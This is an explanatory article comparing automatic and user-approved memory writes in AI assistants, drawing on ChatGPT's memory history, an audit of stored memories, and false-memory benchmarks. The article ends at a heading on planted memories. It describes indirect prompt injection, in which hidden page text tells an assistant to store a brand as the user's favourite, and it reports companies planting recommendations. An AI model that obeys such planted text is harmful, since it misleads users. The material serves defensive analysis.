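# Automatic memory capture versus user-approved memory writes in AI agents

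## How an agent saves a memory, and who can authorise it

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, answers using general knowledge from its training and the text it is currently given. It retains nothing from a conversation afterwards. AI assistants and agents (systems in which the model also acts, for example by searching the web or editing files) therefore use stored memory, which consists of notes that the software keeps outside the model and supplies to it in later sessions. Adding, changing or deleting one of these notes is called a memory write. Products differ considerably in who can authorise a write. Many save whatever the model selects, with or without telling the user, while a few don't use a proposed note until the user approves it. Approval takes the user time and attention, but saving notes without it allows errors into memory.

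### Why a model needs notes

According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, an agent by default starts each session with a fresh context (the text the model can draw on) and loses whatever it built up in the previous session. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, imagines a debugging assistant that works on the same code for a week. Without memory, it rereads the same introductory file every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the program on Friday.

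A longer context does not remove the need for memory. Du cites MemoryArena, a benchmark that requires agents to use in one session what they learned in another. An agent with active memory completed more than 80% of the tasks, but only roughly 45% when researchers replaced that memory with a long context alone.

### From a remark to a stored entry

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) identify four triggers for a memory write in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*. First, a piece of text may explicitly tell the agent to remember something. Second, the developer's standing instructions may tell the agent to save anything relevant, so any incoming text can trigger a write. Third, the session may end or the context may fill up, so the agent condenses the history into notes. Fourth, the agent may finish a task and judge its steps worth saving as a procedure. Dash and colleagues distinguish what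 triggers a write from what determines its content. An explicit instruction both triggers the write and determines the content, but in the other cases the model's judgment determines the content, and the user may not know that a write is happening.

Next, a model words the entry, and it can make mistakes even when nobody intends harm. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a test of memory systems, gives the example of a user whose new fascination with parrots has made them reconsider an old dislike, but the system stores "Dislikes parrots". In another example, the user reports that their health has worsened to poor, but the stored entry still lists it as good. Both are false memories, which are stored entries that are wrong or out of date, or that misrepresent what the user meant. Some systems also record the model's conclusions about the user alongside the user's own statements. The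 user never confirmed these conclusions, and they may be mistaken, as *A Life of Its Own* (2026) points out in a comparison of companion and assistant systems.

Then the software stores the entry. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a component for developers, the model can only send a request containing a command such as "create", a file path and the text for the file. The developer's application carries out the request, so an approval step can be added before it does. The application can run the request at once, run it and show a message, put the text on a waiting list, or stop and ask. Dash and colleagues find that agents typically have no check between the model's decision to write and the permanent store.

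In a later session the application supplies the entry again. Anthropic's tool automatically adds an instruction that the model check its memory directory first. A plain store of this kind returns the entry without the surrounding conversation, so a model that reads "Dislikes parrots" cannot recover the original sentence or see who supplied it. Outsiders can exploit this through indirect prompt injection, in which an AI system reads and follows instructions hidden in a document, web page or message. If the hidden instruction is to remember something, the result is a planted memory, an entry that a third party caused the agent to store. Anthropic warns that the model reads such content as trusted memory in later sessions.

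The user may or may not be present when an agent saves a memory. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, says one advantage of saving memories during the conversation is that the application can notify the user immediately. Saving during the conversation also slows the reply and makes the agent divide its effort between answering and recording memories. Other systems use background synthesis, in which a separate process rereads past conversations and rewrites the agent's memory from them. This avoids the delay, but there may be no one available to answer a question when the memory is written.

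### Storing too much and losing too much

Any rule for memory writes can fail by storing what the agent should not keep, or by losing what it should. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reduces the decision to a threshold:

write(e) = 1 if importance(e) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Here, e is a candidate entry and τ is the importance threshold it must meet to be saved. The system may measure importance by how unexpected e is, by the size of the accompanying reward or penalty, or by asking a model to rate it from 1 to 10. If τ is low, the store fills up with incidental details, which, *AdaMem* (2026) argues, compete with the things the user values. If τ is high, the agent forgets things it needed. How much that matters depends on the job. Du contrasts a medical triage agent, where a missed allergy could be fatal, with a casual recipe recommender.

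Better models ease the trade-off. On one of the *HaluMem* datasets, *MemReader* (2026) reports a model that missed 5.12% of the updates it should have made to existing memories, compared with 52.31% for Zep, an established memory system. But a model that can identify what a conversation contains does not necessarily know which parts the user wants kept, and changing τ does not solve that. An importance score also does not measure whether a statement is true or where it came from, so a planted sentence about the user's favourite brand may well score high.

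With user approval, an entry is saved only if it clears τ and the user agrees. Approval can therefore only remove entries that would otherwise have been saved. It can stop a false or planted memory if the user reads the text and spots the problem. It cannot add a fact that the agent never proposed, and good proposals are lost when the user ignores them.

### Five policies

According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), most memory systems use a fixed extraction rule to decide what to save, rather than treating it as a choice that someone controls. Designers who do treat it as a choice have five basic policies to pick from.

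- Explicit request only: the agent writes to memory when the user tells it to remember something, and at no other time.
- Silent automatic capture: the system decides what to write, and the write takes effect without the user's agreement or any message.
- Automatic capture with a save notice: the system decides in the same way, and a message tells the user that the write has already taken effect.
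- Staged memory: the agent proposes an entry but cannot use it until the user approves it.
- Confirmation prompt: the agent asks about the write, and the user must answer before the agent goes on. Chat SDK's *Tool Approval*, written for developers of chat applications, describes the general mechanism, in which the AI pauses until the user approves or denies an action.

Some products combine automatic saving with user control. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the Claude app saves memories on its own and also accepts requests such as "remember this". By default, it stores nothing about health, religion and other sensitive topics. If the user opts in to saving these, the app shows a notice each time it does so. The person who approves a memory can also be someone other than the user. In Automation Anywhere's *Agent Memory Overview*,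 which covers agents for business software, an administrator reviews pending entries.

Seeq's *AI Assistant Memories*, the help page for an assistant in industrial data software, distinguishes between switching memory on, asking the assistant to remember something, and approving the exact words it stores. A checkbox turns the whole feature on or off. When it is on, the user can type "Remember that I prefer concise explanations", and the assistant drafts an entry. The draft stays pending, and the AI can't use it until the user approves it. If the draft changes an existing entry, the user can compare the old text with the new.

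A user who ticks the checkbox agrees to the memory feature but not to any particular entry, and a user who types a request asks for an entry without having seen it. Only a user who approves the entry itself agrees to its wording, and many assistants leave out that step. On Claude's consumer plans, memory is on by default, so a user may have entries without having done any of the three. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that turning memory off in ChatGPT leaves past chats in place, and that turning it on again may produce new memories from them.

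### One remark about dairy

Suppose that on 3 March a user asks an agent to plan a week of breakfasts and mentions, "I'm off dairy this month." The agent reads a recipe page that recommends an oat milk from Meadowlark, an invented brand. The page also contains a hidden instruction for AI assistants to remember Meadowlark as the user's favourite. Microsoft (2026) found 31 real companies, including food and recipe sites, trying to get their names into assistants' memories, though they used links that pre-fill a prompt rather than hidden page text.

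Suppose also that the model handles both inputs badly. It words the user's remark as "User does not eat dairy", which drops the time limit and will be false in April. A good entry would have been "User is avoiding dairy until 31 March". The model also follows the hidden line and drafts a planted memory, "User's favourite oat milk is Meadowlark".

| Policy | What the agent stores | When the user learns of it | If the user pays no attention |
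|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit request only | Nothing, because the user did not ask | Never; there is no entry | Next week's recipes may contain dairy |
| Silent automatic capture | Both entries | When an answer looks odd, or on opening the memory settings | Both entries go on shaping later sessions |
| Automatic capture with a save notice | Both entries | Just after each save | The same as under silent capture |
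| Staged memory | Two drafts that it cannot use | When the drafts come up for review | Neither draft takes effect, and next week's recipes may contain dairy |
| Confirmation prompt | Nothing until the user answers | Before each save, in the middle of the task | The agent waits; a hasty yes to each question stores both entries |

The top row applies only if the software can tell the user's requests from instructions on the page. A language model receives everything as one stretch of text, so Dash and colleagues list explicit instructions in outside content among the ways to get something into memory. If the policy exists only as an instruction to the model, the model may mistake the hidden line for a request from the user. The application has to check that the request came from the user's message. Even if the user had said "remember that I'm off dairy this month", the model could have stored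 the shortened version.

Capture with a notice differs from silent capture only if the user acts on the notice, and some users will do very little. In the interviews behind *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), one participant did not really notice when AI saved things to memory, and another learned only during the interview that assistants keep memories at all. Users can object immediately if the notice states what was saved, as in "Saved: User does not eat dairy". With the "Memory updated" label described in OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), they had to take further steps to open the list of entries.

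Automatic systems can correct some of their own mistakes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that rewrites "You're going to Singapore in July" as a past trip once July is over. Such a process could retire the dairy entry in April if it still had the original remark. Nothing would prompt it to change the Meadowlark entry, which doesn't expire. A filter on sensitive topics could do worse. If it treated the diet as a health matter, it would drop the only thing the user actually said and might still allow the brand to be saved.

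Staged memory gives the best result of the five if the user reviews the drafts. Augment Code's *How we built Memory Review* describes a coding agent that lets the user edit a draft before saving it. In this example, the user would have to add "until 31 March" to the dairy entry and discard Meadowlark, all for a fact that is useful for four weeks. Drafts that nobody reviews pile up or lapse. Seeq limits each user to 20 pending memories, and Automation Anywhere starts a seven-day timer on each one, which here would run out on 10 March, three weeks before the diet ends.

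A confirmation prompt makes the user answer the question, but it interrupts the breakfast plan twice. It is also more likely to stop one of these entries than the other. Anyone who reads "User's favourite oat milk is Meadowlark" will probably wonder where it came from, but even a careful person could approve "User does not eat dairy", because it looks right on 3 March.

Corrections are also memory writes. When the user says in April that they are eating cheese again, an agent with automatic capture can replace the old no-dairy entry immediately. Under staged memory, the replacement remains a draft until the user approves it, and the agent keeps planning meals without dairy in the meantime.

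## ChatGPT: from a notice at each save to background synthesis

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and has redesigned it twice since. The original design was a list of separate entries, and ChatGPT soon began notifying users when it changed the list. In the current design, a background process continually rewrites the stored information about the user, who can read and correct a summary afterwards. OpenAI has not described an approval step for any of these designs. Since 2024, it has become harder for users to check an entry once and rely on it staying the same.

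### The 2024 list

Users could tell ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself. In one of OpenAI's launch examples, a user mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a jellyfish in a party hat for her birthday card. The model saved these memories during the conversation, using a tool named "bio". OpenAI tried to steer it away from saving sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked. The next section covers an audit of 2,050 stored memories that measured how often the model saved them without being asked.

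By September 2024 the feature had reached free, Plus, Team and Enterprise accounts, and ChatGPT displayed "Memory updated" in the chat after saving a memory. OpenAI said it had added this notice because of feedback from the test. Users could hover over it and click "Manage memories" to read the whole list and delete anything unwanted.

When the notice appeared, the conversation was still on the screen, so the user could compare the entry with what they had just typed. According to OpenAI's help pages, saved memories stay on the list until the user deletes them. A user who had checked an entry therefore needed to return to it only if the facts changed.

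Users did not control the model's criteria for saving memories. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o adjusted when the model saved them. A user's list of memories could therefore start growing faster or slower even if the user had not changed any settings.

### Dreaming

That same month, ChatGPT began drawing on all of a user's past conversations as well as the saved list. OpenAI calls this form of background synthesis "dreaming". Users don't have to say "remember", and no particular message triggers the write. Plus and Pro subscribers got this version first. Free users got a lighter version in June 2025 that carried context over only for a short time.

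A casual request can have lasting effects under such a system. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), a reporter says she once asked for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, and ChatGPT has since remembered that she doesn't care for them. She offers this as an example of useful personalisation, and ChatGPT may well be right about her tastes. But another person could make the same request because they had eaten lentils all week.

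For about a year the saved list and the dreaming process worked side by side. The list became more automatic in October 2025, when ChatGPT began ranking saved memories by how recent they were and how often the user talked about the topic. It kept the highest-ranked entries "top of mind" and moved others into the background, partly to keep the list from filling up. Users could turn the ranking off, raise or lower a particular entry, and restore earlier versions. Unless they did, even an entry they had written and checked might lose its influence.

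In June 2026 OpenAI released a version of dreaming that it considered good enough to work without the saved list. This version maintains the memory automatically and shows the highlights on a page called the memory summary. OpenAI also cut the computing power needed to serve free users to about a fifth of what it had been, which made it practical to offer them the full process. Plus and Pro users got double the memory capacity.

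### OpenAI's case against saved notes

OpenAI mainly criticizes the 2024 system for missing most of what users told it. The model relied on strong cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", and OpenAI compares the result to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot the rest. The system could always save details without a request, but according to OpenAI it caught few of them in practice.

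OpenAI demonstrates the difference with a user who has a few free days after a work trip to Singapore and asks for a plan. Without memory, ChatGPT offers a standard tour of Marina Bay, Chinatown and the botanic gardens. With memory, it plans the days around wildlife photography and breaks from the heat. It also treats strong hotel air conditioning as essential and recommends restaurants with proper tables because the user dislikes cramped seating when eating alone.

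The example is a good argument for automatic capture. Few people would think to save a dislike of cramped seating or want to be asked about it. Under an approval system, the user would have had to decide whether to save each of these preferences, perhaps months before the trip, when none of them seemed to matter.

Saved notes also became outdated. In a second demonstration, the user asks for take-out places that are still open. Using an old memory, ChatGPT answers as if it were 5:19 on a Sunday morning in Singapore and suggests a McDonald's delivery there. With dreaming, the memory reflects that the trip is over, and ChatGPT lists restaurants near the user's home in California.

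The remaining complaint is that the old system left users to manage updates by hand and entries could contradict each other, according to an OpenAI FAQ quoted by the news site Thurrott. OpenAI's example is a list that contains both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". A user asked to approve these entries would probably have accepted both, since each was true when they said it. The problem arose later because nobody revised the first entry after the second was added.

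OpenAI chose these demonstrations to show its product at its best. The company also ran internal evaluations, and Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports the scores:

| What OpenAI measured | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate as time passes | 52.2% | 75.1% |

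In the recall test, OpenAI gives the model requests that call for facts about the user and rewards it for using them correctly. Failures on this test fell from 32.1% to 17.2%. Failures on the time test also fell by nearly half, but the 2026 system still gets about a quarter of the cases wrong.

These gains are large, but they come from comparing two automatic systems, since the 2025 system already combined saved memories with an early form of dreaming. They don't show how ChatGPT would perform with a list that a user had approved and kept up to date. As OpenAI describes them, the tests also give the model credit for using relevant information but not for leaving out things the user would rather it hadn't kept.

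### Correcting the summary afterwards

Once a memory exists, users of the 2026 system can type a correction into a box on the summary page, or highlight a passage and correct only that. They can also tell ChatGPT which topics to raise and when, and ask it what it remembers.

However, OpenAI says the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that the page does not display individually. A user who finds no errors in the summary can therefore still get answers that depend on details it omits. With the 2024 list, users could at least review every saved entry.

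Another option, "Don't mention this again", makes ChatGPT refer to a piece of information less often but does not delete the source. That is enough for some users. Someone who says "don't bring up Stan again", one of OpenAI's examples of a preference, may only want ChatGPT to be tactful, but a user who wants the information deleted has to do much more.

Suppose ChatGPT has learned from an old chat that a user was looking for a new job. To remove this completely, the user has to delete it from the summary and from any saved memory, and then delete the chat, even if it is archived. If a CV in the user's file library contains the same information, the user has to delete that file too, and if an email in a connected Gmail account contains it, the user has to disconnect the account. Disconnecting Gmail does not delete past conversations that already used the email. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted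 saved memories for up to 30 days.

Since May 2026, users have also been able to click a "Sources" icon below a response to see a list of past chats, saved memories, files or emails that helped personalise it. They can correct or delete an item there, or mark it as not relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* describes the memory summary as a complement to this feature.

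Checking at the point of use has an advantage over a notice at each save, because the user can judge whether the information helped. But ChatGPT has already used it by then, and OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor behind a response. Emails also bring in text that other people wrote, which matters for the attacks covered in a later section.

Users can control memory in advance, but only for whole conversations. A temporary chat doesn't create or update memories. Since August 2026 it can use existing ones if the user chooses this at the start, and saving the chat turns it into a regular conversation that memory can draw on. Project-only memory keeps context from a group of chats within that group. A locked chat opens with a PIN or the device's own authentication, and ChatGPT doesn't use new messages in it to personalise regular chats. All of these controls require the user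 to foresee that a conversation will contain something they don't want kept, so they don't help with an unexpected remark in an ordinary chat.

### Notices, the old list and defaults

OpenAI's current help page does not mention any notice or approval request when the background process rewrites a memory. In June 2026 the company promised to notify users in the product when the new system became available to them. That notice is about the system as a whole, and users cannot use it to judge later rewrites.

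ChatGPT does ask for approval before some other actions. Since June 2026, users have been able to choose whether it always asks before using a connected app, asks before making changes, or asks only before important changes. By default, it also asks before sending a text through Apple Messages. A rewritten memory can affect many later answers, but ChatGPT doesn't ask before rewriting one, perhaps because each change looks minor and the user can reverse it.

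OpenAI has some evidence that many users prefer fewer questions. In September 2026 it changed the default for new connections to Health, a feature that uses medical records and fitness data, so that ChatGPT no longer asks each time it uses the data. The company said that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen that setting. These people had decided to connect their health data, so they may be more trusting than most. They were also allowing ChatGPT to read data they had supplied, which is easier to accept than letting it write new statements about them.

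People who prefer the 2024 design can often go back to it by selecting "Saved memories" in Settings, under Personalization and then Memory. This restores a list of separate entries, but ChatGPT may still add to it without a request. Some accounts also have a "Reference chat history" switch. Turning it off stops ChatGPT from using past conversations, and OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT has learned from them for deletion within 30 days. A user who makes both changes has something close to the original system, but still doesn't approve individual entries.

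Defaults have varied by region. When OpenAI extended chat-history memory to Plus and Pro users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland in May 2025, it left the feature off until the user enabled it. Free users there could opt in a month later. Elsewhere, accounts with memory on received the upgrade automatically, and users who had opted out of memory remained opted out. The 2026 version started in the United States, and OpenAI's release notes don't list a separate European default for it.

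OpenAI is more cautious with organisations that handle regulated data. The 2026 system is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in Enterprise accounts with a "Regulated Workspace". An administrator can make it available to some or all members, who then choose whether to use it. OpenAI's patient-data protection agreement with these customers does not cover the feature, so the company tells them not to enter patients' health information when using it. Parents can also turn memory off on a linked teenager's account.

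### Approving a memory that keeps changing

Approval works best on text that stays the same. A user who approves "User is avoiding dairy until 31 March" knows what the agent will read next week. With background synthesis, the user cannot know this, because the process may shorten that statement, merge it with others or drop it. The user approved only the original, and a later version may include a claim the user has never seen.

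ChatGPT could ask for approval again each time it rewrites a memory, but the user would then have more questions to answer. For the Singapore trip, it might ask when the user first mentions the plan, again when the trip begins and again when it ends. If the user ignored the last question, ChatGPT would keep recommending restaurants in Singapore, just as the agent in the dairy example kept avoiding dairy while the correction was waiting for approval.

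This is a strong argument against asking about every change, but a weaker one against asking at all. Changing "You're going to Singapore" to "You went to Singapore" adds very little to what the user said, though the new statement is false if the user cancelled the trip and never mentioned it. Concluding from several chats that the user prefers to travel alone is a much larger inference, and the user might reasonably want to see it before ChatGPT relies on it. An approval step for synthesised memory would have to distinguish between these kinds of change and show the user which conversations each one came from.

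Some information should change only when the user changes it. OpenAI advised using saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always remember, because details from past chats can shift. *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a post on OpenAI's forum, argues that the old entries worked as settings. They could hold exact rules for a complex workflow, and users could inspect each one. The post adds that custom instructions, a separate box where users tell ChatGPT how to respond, fill up too quickly to replace them.

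In July 2026 OpenAI raised the limit on custom instructions from 1,500 to 5,000 characters for several paid plans. Users write these instructions themselves, so they know what they contain without approving a draft. Custom instructions suit standing rules about tone or format better than details that change, such as travel plans and injuries, which users would have to update by hand.

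## An audit of 2,050 memories stored by ChatGPT

OpenAI's tests measure how well ChatGPT recalls facts, not what it has stored about real people. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from users who donated their chat histories. ChatGPT had saved about 96% of them without a detectable request. Most followed from what the user had said, but about 9% had weak support or none. The findings cover the separate entries that ChatGPT saved up to January 2026, before OpenAI introduced the new background synthesis in June.

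### Where the entries came from

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Researchers recruited regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a platform for finding study participants, and asked them to request their data from OpenAI and donate it. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes the full collection of about 138,000 conversations from 300 people.

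Dash and colleagues used data from 80 donors, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Nearly two thirds lived in Europe, and most of the rest lived in the United States. Almost three quarters were men.

The histories include records of the "bio" tool, so the researchers could find each saved entry and the user message just before it. They found entries for 65 of the 80 people, about 32 each on average, spread over 1,058 conversations. Because they worked from conversation logs rather than the list in each person's settings, the count probably includes entries that users later deleted.

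### Entries that nobody asked for

The researchers identified requests by searching the users' messages for terms such as "remember", "note that", "store", "save", "add to memory" and "forget". Only 84 of the 2,050 entries followed a message that contained such a term. Forty of the 65 users never made a detectable request. In an example from the ChatGPT app, someone types "I prefer work life balance" and ChatGPT saves it.

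A search for set phrases would miss "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian", as well as a request that the user made several messages earlier. It could also count "Which store sells oat milk?" as a request to remember something. A bigger problem is that the terms the paper lists are English, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mostly in other languages.

Still, the main finding would hold even if the search had missed many requests. If it missed every request in a language other than English, and the English and non-English groups had similar numbers of entries, the true share of requested entries would be about 8%. If it missed three out of every four requests, the share would be about 16%, and ChatGPT would still have saved more than four in five entries without being asked.

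ChatGPT rarely waited for a request before saving a memory, but it could still miss most of what people told it. Even in conversations where it saved something, it did so after only about 9% of the user's messages. The audit may therefore be compatible with OpenAI's complaint that the old system relied on strong cues such as "remember".

People may welcome an entry they did not request. Someone preparing for a job interview, for example, might be glad that ChatGPT remembered it. The researchers had no record of whether the donors wanted these entries. We also cannot assume that people who left an entry alone agreed with it. In *Ghost of the past* (2024), a study of how people understand assistants' memory, 30 of 40 users were unaware of the notice that a memory had been added.

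### Health, names and wishes

The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label the contents of each entry. It labeled 28% of entries as containing personal data, most often names, and 7% as containing what the GDPR calls special-category data, which includes health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Over half of the 65 people had at least one such entry, and 35% had one about their health.

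One woman described her weight, constant hunger, burning feet and a high blood-sugar result, and asked whether she might have diabetes. ChatGPT saved nearly all of it, including that she was obese by body mass index but considered herself overweight.

OpenAI's exception for explicit requests cannot account for all the sensitive entries. GPT-4o marked 151 entries as special-category data, but the search found only 84 requests of any kind. Even if every request had concerned something sensitive, 67 sensitive entries would have had no detected request.

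These labels are rough. When two of the researchers checked 100 entries, they agreed with GPT-4o only about 74% of the time. The 28% figure also depends on a narrow reading of the law, because GPT-4o's instructions excluded general facts that do not identify anyone, such as a language preference. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, so even a note about someone's hobbies can count as personal data when a company stores it under their account.

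GPT-4o also found psychological information in 52% of entries. Much of it is less intimate than it sounds, because the category covers any reference to a person's mental states, and 73% of its entries recorded desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals. An assistant could hardly personalise its answers without these. But the category also includes entries that many people would want to see before an assistant kept them, such as one about a user who had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family.

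### How closely the entries match what users said

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what the user said. To get this figure, they measured the share of each entry's words that also appeared in the user's history, then averaged those shares across all entries. The remaining 16% is the average share of words that did not match, not the share of entries that were wrong.

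The result also depends on how much text was searched. An entry shared 47% of its words with the user's latest message and 63% with the user's messages from the same conversation. The figure reached 84% only when material from earlier conversations was added. Any longer text will contain more matching words, and the added material included memories written by ChatGPT, so the words would also match if ChatGPT repeated its own earlier mistake.

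A memory can also reverse the meaning of a user's message while using the same words. The false memory described earlier, "Dislikes parrots", shares its key words with a message in which the user said they were reconsidering that dislike.

In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o rated how well each entry followed from the user's history. Dash and colleagues instructed the model to consider only what the user had said or clearly implied.

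| Rating | Share of entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% | A user preparing for an interview asked for help with questions, and ChatGPT saved that they were preparing for it |
| Inferred | 14% | A request for cheap meals that give more energy became a wish to improve energy levels through diet |
| Weakly supported | 5% | "Give me bands like Nirvana" became "User likes Nirvana" |
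| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% | ChatGPT saved a user's name after they uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter |

The two lowest ratings together cover about 185 entries, or nearly three for each person who had any. Some of these entries were probably correct, because GPT-4o could not see uploaded files, which may be where ChatGPT found the name in the last example. But the history again included ChatGPT's earlier memories, so an old error could make a new one look well supported. Two researchers checked 50 of the ratings and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time.

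The 14% of inferred entries are a good place for an approval step. They are plausible, but the user never said them, and a user could confirm or reject most of them at a glance. A well-supported entry can still be a poor one. When a user asked what a line by Schopenhauer meant, ChatGPT saved that they were exploring his concept of the subject, which may have been true only that evening. The ratings also don't measure whether a statement stays true, so a note that someone is avoiding dairy would still get a high rating after the diet ended.

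The researchers also used smaller, openly available models to imitate ChatGPT's memory writing and estimate what it would store if it saved something from every message. The share of entries with sensitive information rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. This suggests that a system that captures more may also capture a higher proportion of sensitive material, though it is only a rough guide to the 2026 synthesis, which works differently. The paper proposes a tool that rewords sensitive queries before the user sends them.

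### Error rates in other automatic systems

An audit of saved entries cannot show what ChatGPT failed to save. HaluMem, the benchmark behind the parrot example, can measure such omissions because it includes a list of what each system should remember. To build it, Chen and colleagues used AI models to create 20 fictional users and their conversations with an assistant. Human annotators then checked more than half of the sessions and judged about 96% of the items correct.

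The conversations also contain traps, in which the assistant states something false about the user and the user doesn't respond to it. A good memory system should ignore the statement. The table gives results for five systems that developers can add to their own agents. The middle column shows the average score, with 1 for a fully supported entry, 0.5 for a partly supported one and 0 for an unsupported one.

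| System | Share of the listed facts it saved | Average support for its entries | Share of false statements it saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 43% | 61% | 43% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43% | 62% | 44% |
| Memobase | 15% | 32% | 19% |
| MemOS | 74% | 60% | 55% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 61% | 48% |

MemOS saved the most facts and the most falsehoods. Memobase avoided most of the falsehoods, but it missed 85% of the facts. User approval would therefore help a system like MemOS much more than one like Memobase.

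Most of the errors came from entries the systems didn't need to save. Entries on the benchmark's target topics scored between 86% and 92%, while the published counts imply that Mem0's roughly 5,700 other entries averaged only about 14%. A system that saved less could therefore avoid many errors without asking the user anything, if it could tell which topics mattered.

Chen and colleagues did not test ChatGPT, so these results do not give its error rate. HaluMem also includes traps, so its scores should be worse than those from ordinary conversations. Several of HaluMem's creators also worked on MemOS, the system that saved the most facts.

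Some systems store events that never happened. In *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a record of shared expenses and added a payment for a sandwich that nobody in the conversation had mentioned. Missing payments were the most common error, but an invented payment can leave someone owing money for a purchase that never happened.

Errors tend to stay in memory once stored. *MemDoctor* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers altered facts in an agent's memory. By the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distortions were still there. The distortions raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. The researchers chose these errors for a test, so "User likes Nirvana" would presumably do less damage, but the results are a good reason to catch a false memory before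 the agent uses it.

### What users say they want

Some people want to approve memories individually. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 people in China, mostly students and young graduates. One wanted to decide whether to add each memory once the system had generated it. Another wanted a warning icon when new information conflicted with an old entry, and then to be asked whether to accept the change. Several wanted to know what the system had inferred about them, and one wanted to see how confident it was.

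Others liked memory because it saved them effort. One participant looked forward to an assistant that understood them without being told everything, which would be hard to achieve if it asked about every entry. Zhang and colleagues propose staged memory but warn that more control can mean more mental effort and privacy fatigue. Interviews can show that people like the idea of reviewing memories, but not whether they would still be reading the drafts a month later.

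Opinions of personalisation vary even among people who know about it. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) observed 20 people building a personal website with ChatGPT and then interviewed them. For eight of them, ChatGPT filled in whole sections with information it already had. Participants generally liked this when the information suited the task and saved them work, and disliked it when ChatGPT brought in details from unrelated conversations.

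Approving an entry would not resolve that second complaint. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, one participant had deliberately started a new conversation and did not want the companion to bring up an earlier personal problem. The same person might be happy for the companion to remember the problem and discuss it another day, so they would need control over when the memory is used as well as whether it exists.

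People may also prefer to set a rule once. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked 146 people about times they had wanted an AI to forget something. The 179 incidents they collected fell into 15 categories, some of which, such as emotionally vulnerable experiences, go beyond the usual legal lists. A filter that covered only the GDPR's special categories would therefore still let an AI store some of what people want it to forget.

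Xu and colleagues then built FENCE, which lets users choose categories in advance and keeps any conversation that touches on them out of memory unless the user makes an exception. Fifteen people tried both FENCE and the usual method of deleting memories afterwards, and described FENCE as easier to use and more trustworthy. They valued deciding once instead of dealing with each disclosure separately.

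The study is good evidence for giving people control before a memory is written, but weaker evidence for asking them to approve each memory, because it did not compare FENCE with approving individual entries. All the participants had also previously wanted an AI not to keep something, and people who have never wanted this may care less about having control.

### Whether one switch covers every inference

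The law doesn't generally require a company to ask before each memory write, and a user's general agreement when turning memory on can cover many writes. Consent is only one of several grounds on which the GDPR allows companies to process personal data. When a company does rely on consent, that consent must be specific and informed, but people give it for a purpose, such as personalising answers, and don't have to give it again for every record.

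Special-category data is harder to cover with a single memory setting, because a company that relies on consent to process it needs the person's explicit consent. The woman who asked about diabetes clearly wanted ChatGPT to use her symptoms in its answer, but it is much less clear that a general memory setting would show she had agreed to a lasting note about her weight and blood sugar.

Informed consent also requires some understanding of what the system does. Several people interviewed by Zhang and colleagues believed that memory lasted only within one conversation, and others thought it meant adding their chats to the model's training data. If they left memory on, they were agreeing to something other than what the product did. Many other users never choose, because memory is on by default.

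Even valid consent doesn't excuse a false entry. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), a legal analysis of AI memory, points out that the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have it corrected. California's privacy law also gives a right to correction, and it treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information. The paper describes a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. The system wrongly concludes that the user is no longer allergic. The user didn't agree to that conclusion by switching on memory, and acting on it could make them ill.

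A company might predict what each user would accept instead of asking. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a way to learn which uses of memory people prefer, but warns against treating a predicted preference as consent to collect or retain personal information. A particular user's preferences may also differ from the average.

Turning on a general memory switch seems adequate as agreement to store an ordinary fact the user has just stated, such as an upcoming job interview. It is much weaker as agreement to store an inference, since the user could not have known what the system would conclude. The right to correct a mistake helps only if the user finds the mistake, and one of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees had turned memory on but never opened the page for managing it.

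## False memories planted through documents, web pages and links

The false memories in the audit came from ChatGPT misreading its users, but outsiders can also create them on purpose. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger used documents, images and web pages to make ChatGPT store invented facts about a user. In 2026 Microsoft reported that ordinary companies were trying to plant recommendations through links. Asking the user before each write should stop an absurd entry such as "The user is 102 years old", but it is a much weaker defence against "The user prefers this supplier", which is closer to what a company would want to plant.

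### What Rehberger showed

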